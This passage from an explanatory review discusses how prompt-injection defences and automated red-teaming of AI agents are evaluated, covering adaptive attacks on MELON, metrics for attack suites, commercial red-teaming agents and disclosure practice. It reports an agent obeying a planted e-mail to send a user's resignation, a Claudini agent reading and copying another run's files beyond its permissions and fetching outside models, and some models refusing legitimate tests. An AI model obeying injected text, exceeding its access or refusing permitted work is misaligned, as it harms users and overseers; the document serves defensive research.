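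The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search's success rate against MELON rose from 76% when it had no information about the second run to 95% when it had full information.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out errors in the scoring. They warn against using the figures to rank the defences, since the tests followed each defence's original set-up. The figures also don't predict how often attacks succeed in use, because most attackers have less time and information.

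People were the strongest attackers. On a selected set of cases, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively broke every case. Although this compares a crowd with a single program, it shows that people can break a defence that withstands a good automated attack. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

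A system that refuses everything would also pass such a test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, in which the attacker knows the policy the defence enforces. The tester reports the attack success rate, the share of ordinary work the agent can still do, how often it has to ask the user for approval, and how much the checks slow it down. Approval requests also affect security, because an attacker can try to persuade the user to agree.

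### Agent-written attacks as a minimum test

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defence should at least withstand attacks written by a coding agent. Their strongest argument is that an agent can do much of the tedious work of adapting and tuning attacks, which developers of defences have often skipped. A valid attack that succeeds is also conclusive evidence that the defence failed the test, whoever wrote the attack.

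The attacks require a moderate amount of computation. For prompt injection, Panfilov and colleagues allowed 10¹⁷ operations per attack on a model with eight billion parameters and 10¹⁸ on one with 70 billion. An A100 graphics processor running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of its peak, would take 17 minutes per attack on the smaller model and 2.8 hours on the larger. Fifty attacks on the larger model would take about 140 processor-hours, in addition to the agent's development runs. A company can easily afford this, but a small university group might have to use a smaller model.

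The need for white-box access is a bigger obstacle, because the agents' algorithms use the target system's gradients. Developers have these for their own models, but outsiders have them only for open models. An outside tester of a closed system would need a different minimum, such as an agent that improves a search using only the system's replies. Gradients may not be the best route anyway, since Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

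The proposal also doesn't specify how strong the test must be. In *Claudini*, an agent based on GLM-5.1 produced a weaker optimiser than ordinary tuning of a published one, so a defence could pass or fail depending on the agent. A usable standard would need to name the agent, the library of known attacks, the budget and the number of runs. It would also need to require the agent to attack the whole defence. The algorithms that broke Meta-SecAlign worked because the defence was part of the model whose gradients they used. Attacking a separate detector or action check would require a new objective.

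Once those details are settled, the test would be a sensible minimum for defences built into open models and for developers testing their own. It would catch weak defences with little effort, but passing it would not show that a defence is robust. Developers could also train a defence against the attacks in the standard test, which is why Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any set of automated attacks as a target.

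### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Testers usually keep a suite of attacks, which can have a high success rate and still be a poor test if the attacks all use the same trick. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, reports that no single attack strategy dominates, so a tester who relies on one will miss failures.

Hu and colleagues measure three other properties of a suite. They start from written safety policies (14 in their experiments) instead of a fixed list of goals.

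- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of attempts produce a distinct successful attack. Two attacks count as distinct if they have few pairs of neighbouring words in common.
- Diversity is the average number of topics among 1,000 successful attacks on a policy. A program finds the topics by grouping texts with similar meanings.
- Fidelity measures how closely the attacks resemble real users' messages. A small language model trained on such messages assigns each text a perplexity, which is higher the more the text surprises it. Fidelity is the perplexity of real messages divided by that of the attacks. If real messages score 20 and attacks score 40, fidelity is 0.5.

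Coverage in this sense depends on whether attacks succeed. A policy can go uncovered because the target system follows it well or because the attacker is weak, so the coverage number alone does not show which policies the tester tried.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, to attack Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the training examples to favour different properties:

| Attacker | Coverage | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
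|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Raising diversity from 181.9 to 346.4 lowered coverage from 92.9% to 85.9%, and raising fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553 lowered it by the same amount. With 14 policies, this drop means that one policy fell below the 10% threshold, possibly by a small margin. The average success rate fell by four to five points. For most purposes, nearly twice as many topics would justify these drops. The attacker trained for all three properties also beat the untrained one on every measure, so the trade-off applies mainly among attackers that are already well trained.

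Hu and colleagues recommend favouring coverage to discover risks, diversity to produce training data, and fidelity to estimate how often a product breaks its policies in real use. However, that estimate still needs a random sample of real use. High fidelity shows that the attacks are worded like users' messages, but not how often users send them, and the suite contains only attacks that worked.

Driving tests need similar measures, with road layouts and types of conflict in place of policies. To measure fidelity, Mei and colleagues compared the attackers' acceleration with that of the recorded vehicles. Their generated function gave more natural acceleration than choosing the vehicle closest in time to a collision, but less natural than the hand-written formula.

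### From a stated objective to a repair

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a commercial agent made by their security company, Dreadnode. An operator states an objective in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 130 scoring methods, runs the test and reports the findings sorted by severity. In a trial on Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025, one operator ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, with a reported success rate of about 85%.

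Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one model, Kimi 2.5, both wrote and judged the attacks, and that nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers. Some models also refuse to set up a legitimate test because they consider the operator's goal harmful. The tester must record such a goal as untested, because the target system was never attacked.

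The tester then has to reproduce each finding. Dheekonda and colleagues' tool records every exchange, so a person can trace a finding back to the attack and the reply. Language models may answer the same attack differently each time, so the tester has to repeat it and report how often it works. Hu and colleagues kept only attacks that succeeded five times out of five. This gives a reliable set, but an attack that works half the time would have only about a 3% chance of being kept, even though it may expose a serious failure.

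People need to review severity because the score measures how fully a reply meets the attack goal, not how much harm it could cause. A reply that is harmless in a writing tool may be dangerous in a system that can move money. Help Net Security points out that when a dashboard shows 232 critical findings, someone still has to decide which are real risks in a particular deployment and which are scoring errors.

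OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. Before choosing an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see. In one example, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted e-mail and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

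OpenAI used such attacks to train a new version of the agent and to improve the monitoring and instructions around it. It then released the update to all users. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Each repaired failure should become a regression test, which the developer runs on every later version to check that the failure has not returned. Passing these tests is little evidence that the system can resist new attacks, and a model trained on them may have memorised the right answers. The developer therefore also needs to search for new attacks, and to run a set of ordinary tasks to check that the repairs have not made the system refuse reasonable requests.

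### Disclosure and containment

A working attack on a deployed system can harm its users, so computer security testers usually tell the developer before publishing and allow time for a repair. Disclosure practice for generated attacks is less settled. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing the Llama Scout findings, which included harmful outputs word for word. Describing the kind of failure would have made the same point with less risk.

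Panfilov and colleagues released all their agents' algorithms and code. They see limited potential for serious misuse because the methods need gradients and are not a large advance on existing attacks. The need for gradients is reassuring for closed systems, but anyone can compute the gradients of an open model. Publication lets others check and repair defences, which is a good reason to release an algorithm, but not to publish attacks that already work against a product in use.

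The agents that write attacks need containment too. In *Claudini*, they had unrestricted permissions on a computing cluster. One agent, based on GPT-5.5, noticed that it was competing with a concurrent run for the same processors, then looked at the other agent's work and copied from it. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. There is no sign that this caused damage outside the experiment, but the agent had reached files it was not supposed to use.

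Separate storage for each run would have prevented this. An agent that writes attacks also should not have passwords for real services or access to any system outside the test. Some of the *Claudini* agents had internet access, and one used it to find a published attack and download another model. A tester can instead supply approved papers and models in advance. The list of permitted targets and the score should be stored where the agent cannot change them, and a person should be able to stop the run from outside.
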